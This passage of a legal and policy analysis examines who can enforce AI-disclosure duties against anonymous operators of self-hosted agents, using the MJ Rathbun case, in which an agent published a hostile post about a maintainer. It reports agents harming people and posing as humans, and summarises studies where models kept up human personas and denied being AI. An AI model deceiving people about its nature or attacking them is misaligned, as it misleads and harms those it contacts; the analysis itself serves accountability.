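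A company that notices a breach can cut off the operator's access, but breaches are harder to notice when an operator switches between companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Each company's terms still applied to its own model's output, but one company's model could have written the profile while another's wrote the comments to Shambaugh. An operator who loses access to one model can also connect the agent to another.

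If the operator runs a downloadable model on their own machine, no company sees the text or can switch the model off. The developer's licence may still prohibit deception, as Llama's did, but the developer would have to learn of a breach from someone else. Many downloadable models are released under permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which contain no rules about disclosure.

### The rules compared

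| Rules | Status disclosure | Principal disclosure | What can happen on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Terms of Service | Not required | Not required; the owner is responsible for the account | GitHub can suspend an account for any reason |
| X's rules for automated accounts | Required: label and bio | Required: bio and linked human-managed account | Reduced visibility, loss of API access or suspension |
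| Reddit's rules for automated accounts | Required: "App" label | Not required | A check for a human, then restrictions or removal |
| Telegram's bot platform | Built into bot accounts, but not ordinary accounts | Not required | Telegram can remove the bot |
| Wikipedia's bot policy | Required: account must be plainly automated | Required: link to the operator's account | Editors block the account |
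| Matplotlib's contribution rule | Not expressly required | Not expressly required, but a human must answer for the code | Maintainers close the submission |
| Email | No common rule | No common rule | Depends on the mail service |
| Model companies' policies in 2025 | Mostly a ban on claiming to be human; Anthropic required disclosure by some agents | Not required | The company can cut off access to a hosted model |

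### Where platforms stand under the AI Act

Platforms that only carry what agents write have no disclosure duties under Article 50. In paragraph 16 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that hosting services and online platforms are not deployers if they merely disseminate AI content made by others. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but the AI Act doesn't require this. Other laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act, may still impose duties on them.

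This seems right for GitHub's part in the MJ Rathbun case, since GitHub hosted the agent's text but had no authority over the agent. The answer would differ for an agent that a platform supplies itself, such as GitHub's Copilot, because the platform could be the agent's provider.

A platform's label doesn't necessarily fulfill an agent provider's obligation under Article 50(1). The Commission considers a word such as "assistant" too vague, and "App" and "Automated" are arguably no clearer, since even a simple script that posts the weather every morning is automated. The label may also be in the wrong place, because X guarantees it on the profile but says only that it may appear on posts. A provider would be safer having the agent say "I am an AI" in its first message.

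### Can a stranger enforce these rules?

Platform and model-company rules usually don't require disclosure in a way a stranger can enforce, because they are contracts between the company and the operator. A stranger who gets an unwanted message from an undisclosed bot on X can report it, but X decides whether to act. The stranger normally can't sue the operator for breaking X's rules.

Contract law has an exception for agreements meant to benefit an outsider. California law, which governs GitHub's terms, generally lets an outsider sue only if benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the contract and a lawsuit would fit its aims. Someone harmed by a machine account could argue that GitHub makes owners responsible to protect other people. That argument has some chance, but the clause protects GitHub at least as much as it protects them. Users must also release GitHub from claims arising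 from their disputes with each other, so a maintainer with an account would struggle to hold GitHub responsible instead.

The clause could still help a plaintiff who sues on other grounds, such as defamation, because an operator who has accepted responsibility for everything a machine account does would find it harder to argue that the agent acted alone.

Maintainers are in a better position within their own projects, because they write the rules and can apply them without anyone's permission, as Shambaugh did when closing MJ Rathbun's submission. But matplotlib's rules did not apply to the agent's blog, where it published its reply.

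## Who can enforce a disclosure duty against an unidentified operator?

In the EU, a market surveillance authority can enforce Article 50 of the AI Act against an operator who counts as a provider or deployer. In California, public prosecutors can probably enforce the BOT Act. But these enforcers can't fine or sue an operator they can't identify, and the person contacted usually has only an account name and a few messages as evidence. Enforcement therefore often depends on whether somebody can make GitHub, a server company or a model company reveal who its customer is.

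### Complaining to a market surveillance authority

Suppose an agent argues with a software maintainer in Lithuania without disclosing that it is an AI. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The maintainer could complain without proving any harm, and so could a colleague who only read the exchange. The European Commission says in paragraph 151 of the Guidelines that authorities can also act on their own initiative.

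A market surveillance authority can investigate, request corrective measures and impose penalties. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also lists access to providers' documentation, data sets and source code. According to the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, authorities can access source code only for high-risk systems, and only under certain conditions. Most agents that write to strangers aren't high-risk. That limit hardly matters for OpenClaw, because anyone can download its code. The authority would learn more from the operator's personality file and mail settings, but it would need to find the operator first.

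The authority must take the maintainer's complaint into account in its work, but the Act gives the maintainer no right to a decision or compensation. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell complainants the outcome, and they can go to court if it does nothing.

An authority could also turn to OpenClaw's foundation, which is easier to find than the operator. If the foundation is a provider, which is uncertain, the authority could order it to make disclosure a default in the software. Operators could still switch disclosure off, but the default would probably help more strangers than fining one operator would.

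### When the AI Office is competent

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, handles only a few complaints about AI systems. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the two situations in which it has exclusive competence:

- The same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on.
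- The system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Facebook or Google Search, or is itself one.

A few kinds of system stay with national authorities even then, including some used in critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

If Claude Code failed to disclose that it was an AI, the complaint would go to the AI Office, because Anthropic supplies both the model and the agent. If a hobbyist connected Anthropic's model to OpenClaw, a complaint about the resulting agent would go to a national authority. A complaint about NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's own models, would probably go to the AI Office. An agent that only posts on Facebook isn't part of Facebook, so national authorities would handle complaints about it.

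The AI Office's powers also mostly concern providers. According to a footnote in the Guidelines, the Office can enforce the labelling rules for deepfakes and published text only if the company that provides both the model and the system is also the deployer. A national authority would therefore have to enforce those rules against a freelancer who uses Claude Code to publish unlabelled articles.

This division makes complaining harder for strangers, who often can't tell what software an agent runs on. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* helps a little because the AI Office tells people if their complaint is outside its remit and may, with their consent, forward it to a national authority. Complainants have to give their name and contact details, even if the operator hasn't disclosed theirs.

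### How many national authorities are working?

Published counts of the authorities range from eight to about 2,000 because they measure different things. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. CMS's figure of about 2,000 includes product-safety bodies of every kind, such as Greece's recycling agency. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identifies 41 market surveillance authorities that have a role, at least on paper, across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

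According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks each country's progress, nine member states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires as of 17 June 2026, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. Twelve had made some progress, such as a draft law, and six had designated nobody. Lithuania was among the nine, so the maintainer there could send a complaint to a designated authority, but a maintainer in Austria, where OpenClaw began, could not.

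Even the count of nine may be too high. The institute counts Denmark as settled because of a law that took effect in August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that four days after Article 50 began to apply, the responsible Danish ministry said it was still working on designating supervisors. A bill to set up the supervision had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. The 2025 law presumably covers only other parts of the AI Act. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

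About a third of member states had designated an authority when the duty began. The number has probably risen since, because several countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had bills in progress. The Dutch data protection authority, which warned the public about OpenClaw in February, was waiting for the Dutch bill to give it powers under the AI Act. A designated authority may also lack staff who can handle a complaint about an anonymous GitHub account.

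### The enforcement record since August 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority seems to have publicly opened a case under Article 50. The AI Office's first known enforcement step was to send more than 30 AI companies information requests about safety, security and copyright on 1 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents. Neither step concerned telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

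Four months is a short time for a new regime, and a national authority may be investigating something it hasn't announced. But the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Regulators who are busy with dangerous capabilities in the largest models, or who don't yet have a legal mandate, are unlikely to make a hobbyist's undisclosed agent one of their first cases.

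### Can a hobbyist face a €15 million fine?

On paper, Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines for breaching Article 50 of up to €15 million or, "if the offender is an undertaking", up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the limit is the lower of the two. The term "undertaking" comes from EU competition law, where it covers anyone engaged in economic activity, including a sole trader.

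A freelance programmer with an annual turnover of €40,000 can't be fined more than €1,200, because the maximum for an SME is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. The percentage only exceeds €15 million for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

| Offender | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a turnover of €1 billion | €30 million | €30 million |
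| Sole trader with a turnover of €40,000 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| Hobbyist who is not an undertaking | Does not apply | €15 million |

A hobbyist has no business turnover and isn't an enterprise, so Article 99, read literally, leaves them with the fixed cap of €15 million, which is 12,500 times the freelancer's cap. The 2026 amendments didn't correct this. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended article, a new paragraph extends the lower limit to somewhat larger companies but not to private individuals.

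The cap matters only to hobbyists who have a duty, which in practice means those who count as the provider of an agent they built. If one of them took monthly sponsorship for the agent, they would probably become an undertaking, and their maximum fine would fall from €15 million to 3% of their income. The legislators probably never considered this strange result.

The nominal cap would have almost no bearing on what a hobbyist pays, because fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Authorities have to weigh the breach's seriousness and duration, whether it was intentional, and how far the offender cooperated. A court would be unlikely to accept a hobbyist paying more than the maximum a professional could owe for sending the same email without disclosure. For a first offence, a warning or a fine of a few hundred euros seems realistic. Bodil Lindqvist paid roughly that amount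 for her parish web pages.

A hobbyist could also argue by analogy that the SME limit applies. But a hobbyist has no turnover, so a limit of 3% of turnover would be zero, and a court would hesitate to make all hobbyists immune from fines. A start-up with no turnover in the preceding year could make the same argument directly from the text.

Article 99 sets a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million, or 1% of turnover, for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. For the freelancer, the maximum is €400. An authority can't send such a request to an operator nobody has found. The stranger receives no money from either fine.

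### What the public evidence on MJ Rathbun could show

Scott Shambaugh had more help than most people contacted by an agent would have. After he asked for forensic tools, a reader named Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to analyse the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh expanded it into a fuller data set and published the files.

The data suggested that software had run the account for 59 hours without a break, but did not show who had set it up. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but the agent was often replying to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were online. Even a clear pattern would have narrowed the operator's location only to a broad strip of the world.

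One of his readers ran an image search on the profile photo and found that it showed Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. That explained the name and the crabs, but not who had chosen them. The same reader reasonably suspected from the agent's typing errors that a human was involved, but the errors couldn't show who it was.

Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable". This was accurate for someone working with public data, since he learned more only when the operator chose to write to him. A court could probably have found out more, because several companies must have had records of the operator.

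### What companies know about an operator

| Company | What it probably has | When that doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, such as GitHub or X | An email address, log-in times and internet (IP) addresses | The operator used a throwaway email address and hid their connection |
| Server company | Billing details and the addresses used to manage the machine | The agent runs on a computer at home |
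| Model company | An account, payment details and, for a limited time, the text sent and received | The operator runs the model locally |
| Internet provider | The name and address of the customer behind an IP address at a given time | The records are too old, or the operator used a VPN (a service that hides a user's IP address) |

Identifying an operator often requires records from two companies. The platform supplies an IP address, and the internet provider matches it to a customer. A payment card is a quicker way to identify an operator, and many operators have one on file with a model company because the most capable models aren't free.

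MJ Rathbun's operator spread the agent's work across several model companies so that none could see all of it, but as a result more companies had an account for the operator. An investigator would need accurate details from only one of them to name the operator. They might also need the text of the operator's instructions, which may no longer exist, to prove who ordered the attack on Shambaugh.

Most hobbyists don't try very hard to hide their identity. An operator who pays for a model with their own card and runs the agent on their home connection is anonymous to a stranger, but not to someone who can compel companies to identify their customers.

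### Getting the name in the EU

A market surveillance authority isn't especially well placed to identify an operator. Its powers come largely from a 2019 regulation on product safety, which lets it demand information from "economic operators", including who owns a website. The AI Act extends that term to providers and deployers of AI systems, but GitHub is neither when it only hosts what someone else's agent writes. An authority might therefore need a separate power under national law to make GitHub name an account holder. The Digital Services Act sets out how platforms must respond to official orders for information about a user, but the legal basis for those orders has to come from other law.

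Data protection authorities may find it easier to identify the operator. Under the GDPR, they can order both controllers and processors to supply any information they need for their tasks. A processor handles personal data on someone else's behalf, and a server company that stores an agent's notes on a maintainer fits that description fairly well. These authorities also exist in every member state and have handled complaints for years. If an agent has collected data about someone and the household exemption doesn't apply, I expect a GDPR complaint to be the better way to find out who runs it.

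The stranger can also go to court. Irish courts can order a company involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, which is useful because several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. German courts can order platforms to hand over basic customer data when a user's post amounts to insult or defamation. Both procedures require a legal wrong against the person asking, and it's doubtful whether a missing AI notice would qualify by itself.

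Police and prosecutors have the strongest tools for identifying an operator. Under EU rules on electronic evidence that apply from August 2026, they can directly order a company in another member state, or the representative of a foreign company that offers services in the EU, to identify a user. But these rules cover criminal proceedings, and breaking Article 50 normally leads only to an administrative fine.

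### Getting the name in the US

An American who doesn't know whom to sue can file a case against "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the platform. Federal privacy law limits what a platform may disclose about the contents of private messages, but generally allows it to give a civil litigant the account holder's details.

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so courts don't automatically grant requests to identify an anonymous speaker. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required plaintiffs to try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements they objected to and produce evidence for each part of their claim. The court then weighed the strength of the case against the speaker's right to remain anonymous. California courts also require enough evidence to support the claim before unmasking someone.

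An operator may be able to rely on these protections even if an AI wrote the text, because the subpoena would expose a person. The argument is weaker if the operator denies writing or approving the post. Courts have rarely had to consider this.

A stranger in Europe can also use these companies' records to identify the operator. Section 1782 of the US judicial code lets a federal court order people and companies in its district to provide evidence for a case abroad, and foreign plaintiffs have used it to identify anonymous posters. A maintainer in Lyon could sue in France and ask a court in California to order GitHub to disclose the account's details. This would cost far more than most people would spend to pursue an irritating comment.

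All of this requires a legal claim. In most of the US, someone who only wants to know who sent them a polite but suspicious email can't get a subpoena, because no law gives them a right to that information.

### Who can bring a BOT Act claim?

Since the BOT Act names no enforcer, anyone seeking to enforce it would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation. The Attorney General can also subpoena records before suing, which helps when nobody knows who the operator is.

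A private person can sue only if they lost money or property because of the violation. A café owner who paid $200 to the agent posing as Dana, the experienced web developer, could probably sue to get the money back. A maintainer who wasted an afternoon arguing with an agent couldn't sue, and neither could a voter who was persuaded by a fake retired teacher.

In more than seven years, no prosecutor seems to have announced a case under the BOT Act, and no reported decision seems to have held anyone liable under it. Some bot operators may have complied because of it, but there is little evidence either way. The Act's narrow scope and its intent requirement probably explain some of the lack of cases. A law like this is also hard to enforce through complaints, because people who don't realise they are talking to a bot have no reason to complain.

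### Defamation, harassment and fraud

A stranger who has suffered real harm may do better under older laws, which don't require the operator to be a provider or deployer, or to have had a commercial aim.

Defamation fits the MJ Rathbun case best, and Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but he would have had a difficult case in the US. A plaintiff has to identify a false statement of fact, and a court could treat accusations of hypocrisy and gatekeeping as opinion. He would also have had to prove that the operator was at fault, which for a private plaintiff normally means at least negligence. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

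The operator's claim not to have read the post would help them against an accusation of lying, but it might support a claim of negligence. Letting software publish unread articles about named people seems careless, especially after telling it not to ask first. Courts have little experience with text that no human read before publication, so it's unclear how they would rule. Shambaugh couldn't easily have sued GitHub instead, because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what others post.

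**Harassment** laws usually require repeated conduct. In California, a court can order someone to stop a course of conduct that seriously alarms, annoys or harasses a particular person and serves no legitimate purpose. Daily emails from an agent after the recipient had asked it to stop might qualify, but a single hostile blog post probably wouldn't. The conduct must also be knowing and wilful, so an operator who never looked at the agent's messages would have a defence until somebody told them what it was doing. The court would again need the operator's name, because it can't serve an order on an unknown person.

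**Fraud** requires a knowingly false statement, made to get another person to act on it, and a resulting loss. The café owner could base a claim on the invented experience if the operator wrote that description or knew about it. A claim based on the agent's failure to say it was an AI would be much harder, because silence usually counts as fraud only when there is a duty to speak, and there is no general duty to disclose.

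None of these claims fits the person whose gym reservation an agent cancelled. The gym might have a case for unauthorised access to its booking system, depending on what the user had asked the agent to do. The person who lost their place would probably just complain to the gym.

Even a successful claim of this kind comes after the harm and concerns what the agent said or did. An agent that sends truthful, courteous emails under a human name will usually break none of these laws, even if many recipients think it is human. The threat of a lawsuit gives operators a reason to stop their agents from lying about people or insulting them, but very little reason to disclose that an AI is writing. It may even discourage operators from giving their own names, since that makes them much easier to sue.

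## Which proposed changes would reach these agents?

Most proposed changes would act before an agent misleads somebody, whereas fines and lawsuits come afterward and depend on finding the operator. The proposals would build disclosure into the agent framework or the language model, give agents credentials that other people can check, make platforms label agents, or place a simple duty on whoever runs an agent.

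How well each change would work depends largely on the operator, and three kinds are worth keeping apart:

- A careless operator has never thought about disclosure and keeps the settings that came with the software.
- An indifferent operator knows that strangers might want to know, but won't go to any trouble over it. They will switch a notice off if maintainers start rejecting the agent's work because of it.
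- A deceptive operator wants people to believe that a human is writing, as a romance scammer does.

MJ Rathbun's operator doesn't fit neatly into one group. They seem to have been careless about whether the agent disclosed that it was an AI, but they took some trouble to stay anonymous. A change that got the agent to disclose that it was an AI might still not have revealed the operator's name.

### Disclosure as the framework's default

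The easiest change would be for OpenClaw and similar frameworks to turn disclosure on by default. In paragraph 24 of the Guidelines, the European Commission encourages developers of open-source components to help identify AI interactions where this is "proportionate and feasible". OpenClaw's foundation could make this change even if it has no duty as a provider.

Some open-source developers want the same thing. In a half-joking imitation of an internet standard, Nesbitt (2026) writes that an "Artificial Contributor" to a software project must disclose its involvement, and defines the operator of a self-hosted agent as "whoever last edited the config file". OpenClaw agents can edit their own files, so under this definition an agent could become its own operator, leaving nobody else responsible. MJ Rathbun claimed roughly this when it named itself as its deployer.

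A framework's developers can put the default in the agent's instructions or in the code that sends its messages. Among OpenClaw's instruction files, AGENTS.md is a better place for it than SOUL.md, the personality file. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the framework inserts AGENTS.md into the prompt at every turn, whereas the agent reads SOUL.md only because of an instruction in AGENTS.md.

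Some evidence suggests that adding one specific instruction makes models more likely to disclose that they are AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested sixteen open-weight models (models anyone can download) instructed to act as professionals such as a neurosurgeon. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. A default instruction should therefore mention AI status explicitly, though even the more specific line failed in a third of responses. The test also covered only answers to questions, and an agent that writes to strangers needs to disclose without being asked.

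A label that the mail tool adds is more reliable, but agents don't always use the tools they come with. When Bau Lab's agents needed email, they installed software that connects to the Proton Mail service, configured it and used it to send messages, without anyone telling them how. A label added by OpenClaw's own mail tool would not have appeared on any of those emails, so a sensible default would use both methods.

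Either is easy to remove. OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* shows that set-up copies the templates into the operator's workspace as ordinary text files. An operator can delete a line in seconds, and anyone who can edit the code can remove the label. Improving the template also wouldn't by itself change the copies that operators already have.

This change would probably work very well with careless operators, because they would leave the default alone. An indifferent operator would keep the default until it became inconvenient, and a deceptive one would remove it immediately.

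### Disclosure by the model

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models should always disclose that they are AI when somebody directly asks. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper distinguishes a model's identity from its role, so a model playing a character could answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" or "Are you my girlfriend?", but not to "Are you a human?"

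Disclosure trained into a model goes wherever the model goes, whereas an application's developer can leave out an on-screen label. Companies could use familiar methods to train this behaviour, such as rewarding honest answers, writing the rule into the principles a model learns from, or teaching the model to keep disclosing even when its instructions forbid it. They could also add a filter that detects questions about identity and corrects evasive answers.

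Current models don't reliably disclose that they are AI. Gausen and colleagues asked six text models 20 versions of the question under 35 different sets of instructions. Most models disclosed almost every time as a "helpful assistant", but less than half the time when given a simple human persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane. When the instructions forbade disclosure, all six disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a line that told the models always to disclose when asked still left the rate below 25%. A disclosure line in a framework would probably be just as weak if the operator wrote the opposite instruction in another file.

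*RealityTest* (2026), a later study from the same institute, used questions from real people. The researchers described ambiguous conversations to about 750 participants in 49 countries and had them write or speak what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. Participants asked directly in only 31% of the responses. In others, they asked about personal life, set a test such as a video call, or never raised the question of AI.

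The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models, which disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. Disclosure rates varied more with the wording of the question than with the model. The models that disclosed most often did so far less often after a single instruction never to say they were AI.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told three commercial models to keep up a human persona, as a deceptive operator might. They asked every model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model ever disclosed that it was an AI.

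| Study | No persona | Human or professional persona | Told to hide it or pass as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | Almost 100% for most models | Under 50% for most models | Below 1.5% |
| *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, sixteen open-weight models | 99.8% to 99.9% | 36.2% on average | – |
| *RealityTest*, the best three text and three speech models | 75% to 91% | 52% to 78% | 3% to 27% |
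| *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, three commercial models | – | – | 0% |

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the pattern is consistent, and it matters for self-hosted agents because their frameworks encourage operators to give them personas. An operator who tells an agent that it is a "scientific programming God" may unintentionally make it less likely to disclose that it is an AI.

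Better training could fix much of this, though it would make models slightly worse at role-play. But as Gausen and colleagues accept, it would help only people who ask. Someone reading an agent's blog post can't ask the agent anything, and someone who gets a normal-looking email has no reason to. Training models to disclose that they are AI without being asked would be harder, because they often lack information about who will read their output.

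Gausen and colleagues also claim that the application's builder can't remove disclosure that developers have built into the model. That claim is too strong for downloadable models, because an operator with enough skill can retrain one. But for models that companies run on their own servers, built-in disclosure is one of the few proposals that could make a deceptive operator's agent reveal that it is an AI.

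### Identifiers and proof of delegation

Strangers would learn more about an agent if it carried a credential they could check. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that deployers attach identifiers to some of an agent's outputs. An identifier could show only that an agent was involved, or it could point to a particular agent and a card with information about it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes IDs for individual instances, such as a single chat session, because two copies of the same model can do very different things for different people. It finds the case for IDs strongest where an AI makes financial transactions or contacts humans.

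An identifier by itself doesn't prove who sent the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that lets outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person and that this person has authorised what it is doing. The paper argues that the need is the same whether a company hosts the agent or somebody runs it locally.

Such systems rely on digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature came from the matching private key. For a self-hosted agent, the process could go like this:

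1. The operator proves their identity to an issuer that others trust, such as a government or a registry, and receives a digital credential.
2. The framework creates a pair of keys for the agent.
3. The operator signs a statement that names the agent's public key, what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. When the agent contacts someone, it attaches this statement and signs the message with its own private key.
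5. The recipient's software checks the signatures, traces the permission back to the issuer and confirms that nobody has revoked it.

*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) formally defines the last step. The recipient's software accepts a request only if all credentials are valid, the agent proves that it controls them, and an unbroken chain of permissions links the agent to a trusted root and covers the action. On a site like GitHub, a maintainer might then see a note that a submission came from an AI agent acting for a verified person who had allowed it to propose code until the end of June.

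Part of this already exists in Web Bot Auth, which lets a program sign its requests to a website with a private key that only its operator holds. Tech Policy Press compares a program without such a signature to a person in costume shouting that they are a police officer, and a program with one to an officer whose badge people can check. However, the signature goes to the website's software, so a maintainer would learn of it only if the site passed the information on. The signature also proves only that the sender holds a particular key, and doesn't reveal the operator's name.

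The EU Digital Identity Wallets mentioned in the Commission's Guidelines could supply the name, because a member state vouches for the holder's identity. The Commission also mentions proposed European Business Wallets for companies. But operators don't have to use either wallet for an agent.

Companies have moved fastest on payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a mandate tied to a particular transaction's contents, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. Merchants lose money on unauthorised purchases, so they have a reason to pay for such checks, but nobody has a comparable reason to pay for checks on emails from a hobbyist's agent. Official standards are at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST released a concept paper on agents' identity and access in February 2026, according to Built In's *Why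 We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now*.

Researchers disagree somewhat on who should issue the identifiers. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, reports the view that an authoritative registry should record an owner for every identity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that software generates cryptographically, without a central provider. Hobbyists would probably prefer these too, and a maintainer could use them to recognise a returning agent. But the maintainer couldn't use an identifier to find the person behind the agent if nobody had checked who created it.

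The main weakness is that an agent can omit its credential. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a service which expects only agents can demand an ID, but that this is harder for one which also serves people. Matplotlib and email both serve people, so an agent without an ID looks just like a person there. Closing the gap would mean requiring people to prove that they are human, which is a lot to ask of someone correcting a typo in the documentation.

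A careless operator would therefore have an ID only if setup created one with almost no effort on their part. An indifferent operator would get one if a platform they used required it. A deceptive operator would leave it out or steal someone else's.

### Duties on platforms and hosts

Some platforms already label automated accounts under their own terms. Legislators could require platforms to offer bot accounts, label them and link each one to an account run by a human.

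Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It would require large platforms to let users delegate their access to AI agents, and the companies that provide those agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. NIST would choose or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity, permissions and actions.

The bill fits self-hosted agents poorly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it was written on the assumption that consumers get agents from outside providers, and that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. A hobbyist who registered as their own provider would owe duties of loyalty and care mostly to themselves. Strangers would gain little from those duties, which protect the agent's user, though verified identities might help them indirectly.

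A law could also require companies that rent out servers to ask customers whether they run agents and to keep a record of the answers. This would make operators easier to trace, but it would miss every agent on a home computer and burden many customers who run ordinary websites.

Platform duties would work best on indifferent operators, who would rather tick a box than lose an account. They would also reach careless operators if the platform noticed the agent and prompted them. Platforms would catch some deceptive operators, but catching more would also mean flagging more innocent people, who would then have to prove they were human. Small forums couldn't afford much detection, and email has no single platform that could carry out the duty.

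### A duty on the person who runs the agent

The EU could narrow the AI Act's personal-use exclusion so that it no longer covers agents that post publicly or contact people outside the operator's private life. Judges have already made a similar distinction in data protection law.

By itself, however, this would restore only the duties of deployers, so MJ Rathbun's operator might have had to label the blog post but not the comments on GitHub. To cover the comments, legislators would also have to give deployers a new duty, such as making sure that an agent tells the people it contacts that it is an AI. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built on disclosure by providers don't deal adequately with how responsibility is split when many different people develop and deploy an agent. A duty on deployers would help with that problem.

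In the US, California's failed AB 410 is the nearest thing to a general bot law. At the federal level, Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced U.S. Congress' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) in July. The bill applies to any "person" and defines bots to include AI agents. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, explains that it contains two separate bans:

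- Nobody may send a bot to a website without disclosing its identity and purpose if the visit is likely to "damage, impair, or burden" the site.
- Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI.

MJ Rathbun would probably have fallen outside both bans, because a single code submission hardly burdens GitHub and there is little evidence that the operator intended the agent to pass as human. The second ban fits a deceptive operator well, but the disclosure the bill describes goes to the website, not to its users. Like the AI AGENT Act, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

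A better rule would simply require anyone who lets an AI agent contact other people without reviewing its messages to make sure the agent tells them it is an AI. An operator would need only one line of text to comply, and the penalty for a first breach could be a warning.

Many careless operators would never hear of such a law, but framework developers would, and they might change their defaults. Indifferent operators would have a reason to leave the notice on. The law would rarely stop deceptive operators, but if it let recipients sue, they could ask a court to identify the person behind an agent even when its messages were otherwise lawful. People could also use that power to harass operators they disliked, so courts would have to keep the protections they already apply to anonymous speakers.

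### China's declaration rule

China already requires people who post AI-generated content on online platforms to declare it, and requires platforms to provide a way to do so. These duties come from its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025. The user's duty has no exception for hobbyists, but it covers only published content, so it wouldn't apply to an agent's private emails.

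Platforms also have to check what people post and label it according to what they find. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user declares it AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has neither but detects other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated.

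People can ask an AI service for output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. This allows legitimate uses while making abusers easier to trace.

Large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin added declaration tools when the rules took effect. In February 2026, China's internet regulator announced action against thousands of accounts over unlabelled AI content. This suggests that there is some enforcement and that many people still don't declare AI content, but the figures don't measure what share of it carries a label.

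The system probably works better for images and videos than for an agent's comments. Text typed into a comment box has no file metadata, so the platform has to rely on the declaration or its own detection. The rule is also written for human posters. An agent that fills in the form has to make the declaration itself, which may depend on its instructions.

China's government can find operators more easily because platforms must verify their users' identities, usually through a phone number. A stranger still sees only an account name. The need to find out who runs a coding agent seems far too small to justify letting the state identify everyone who posts online.

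### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Careless operator | Indifferent operator | Deceptive operator | Does the stranger learn who is behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default in the framework | Works well | Works until the notice is inconvenient | Fails | Only what the operator typed at set-up |
| Disclosure by the model | Works if asked, but less well under a persona | Same | Mostly fails today; better training could help with hosted models | No |
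| Identifiers and credentials | Work if set-up is automatic | Work where a platform requires them | Mostly fail | Yes, or a pseudonym that can lead to the operator |
| Platform labels and registration | Work if the platform prompts the operator | Work well | Catch some | Possibly an account name |
| Duty on the operator | Weak, unless it changes the defaults | Fairly good | Weak, but could help to unmask them | Only if the law requires it |
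| China's declaration rule | Fairly good for public posts | Fairly good for public posts | Catches some | No, but the platform can identify them |

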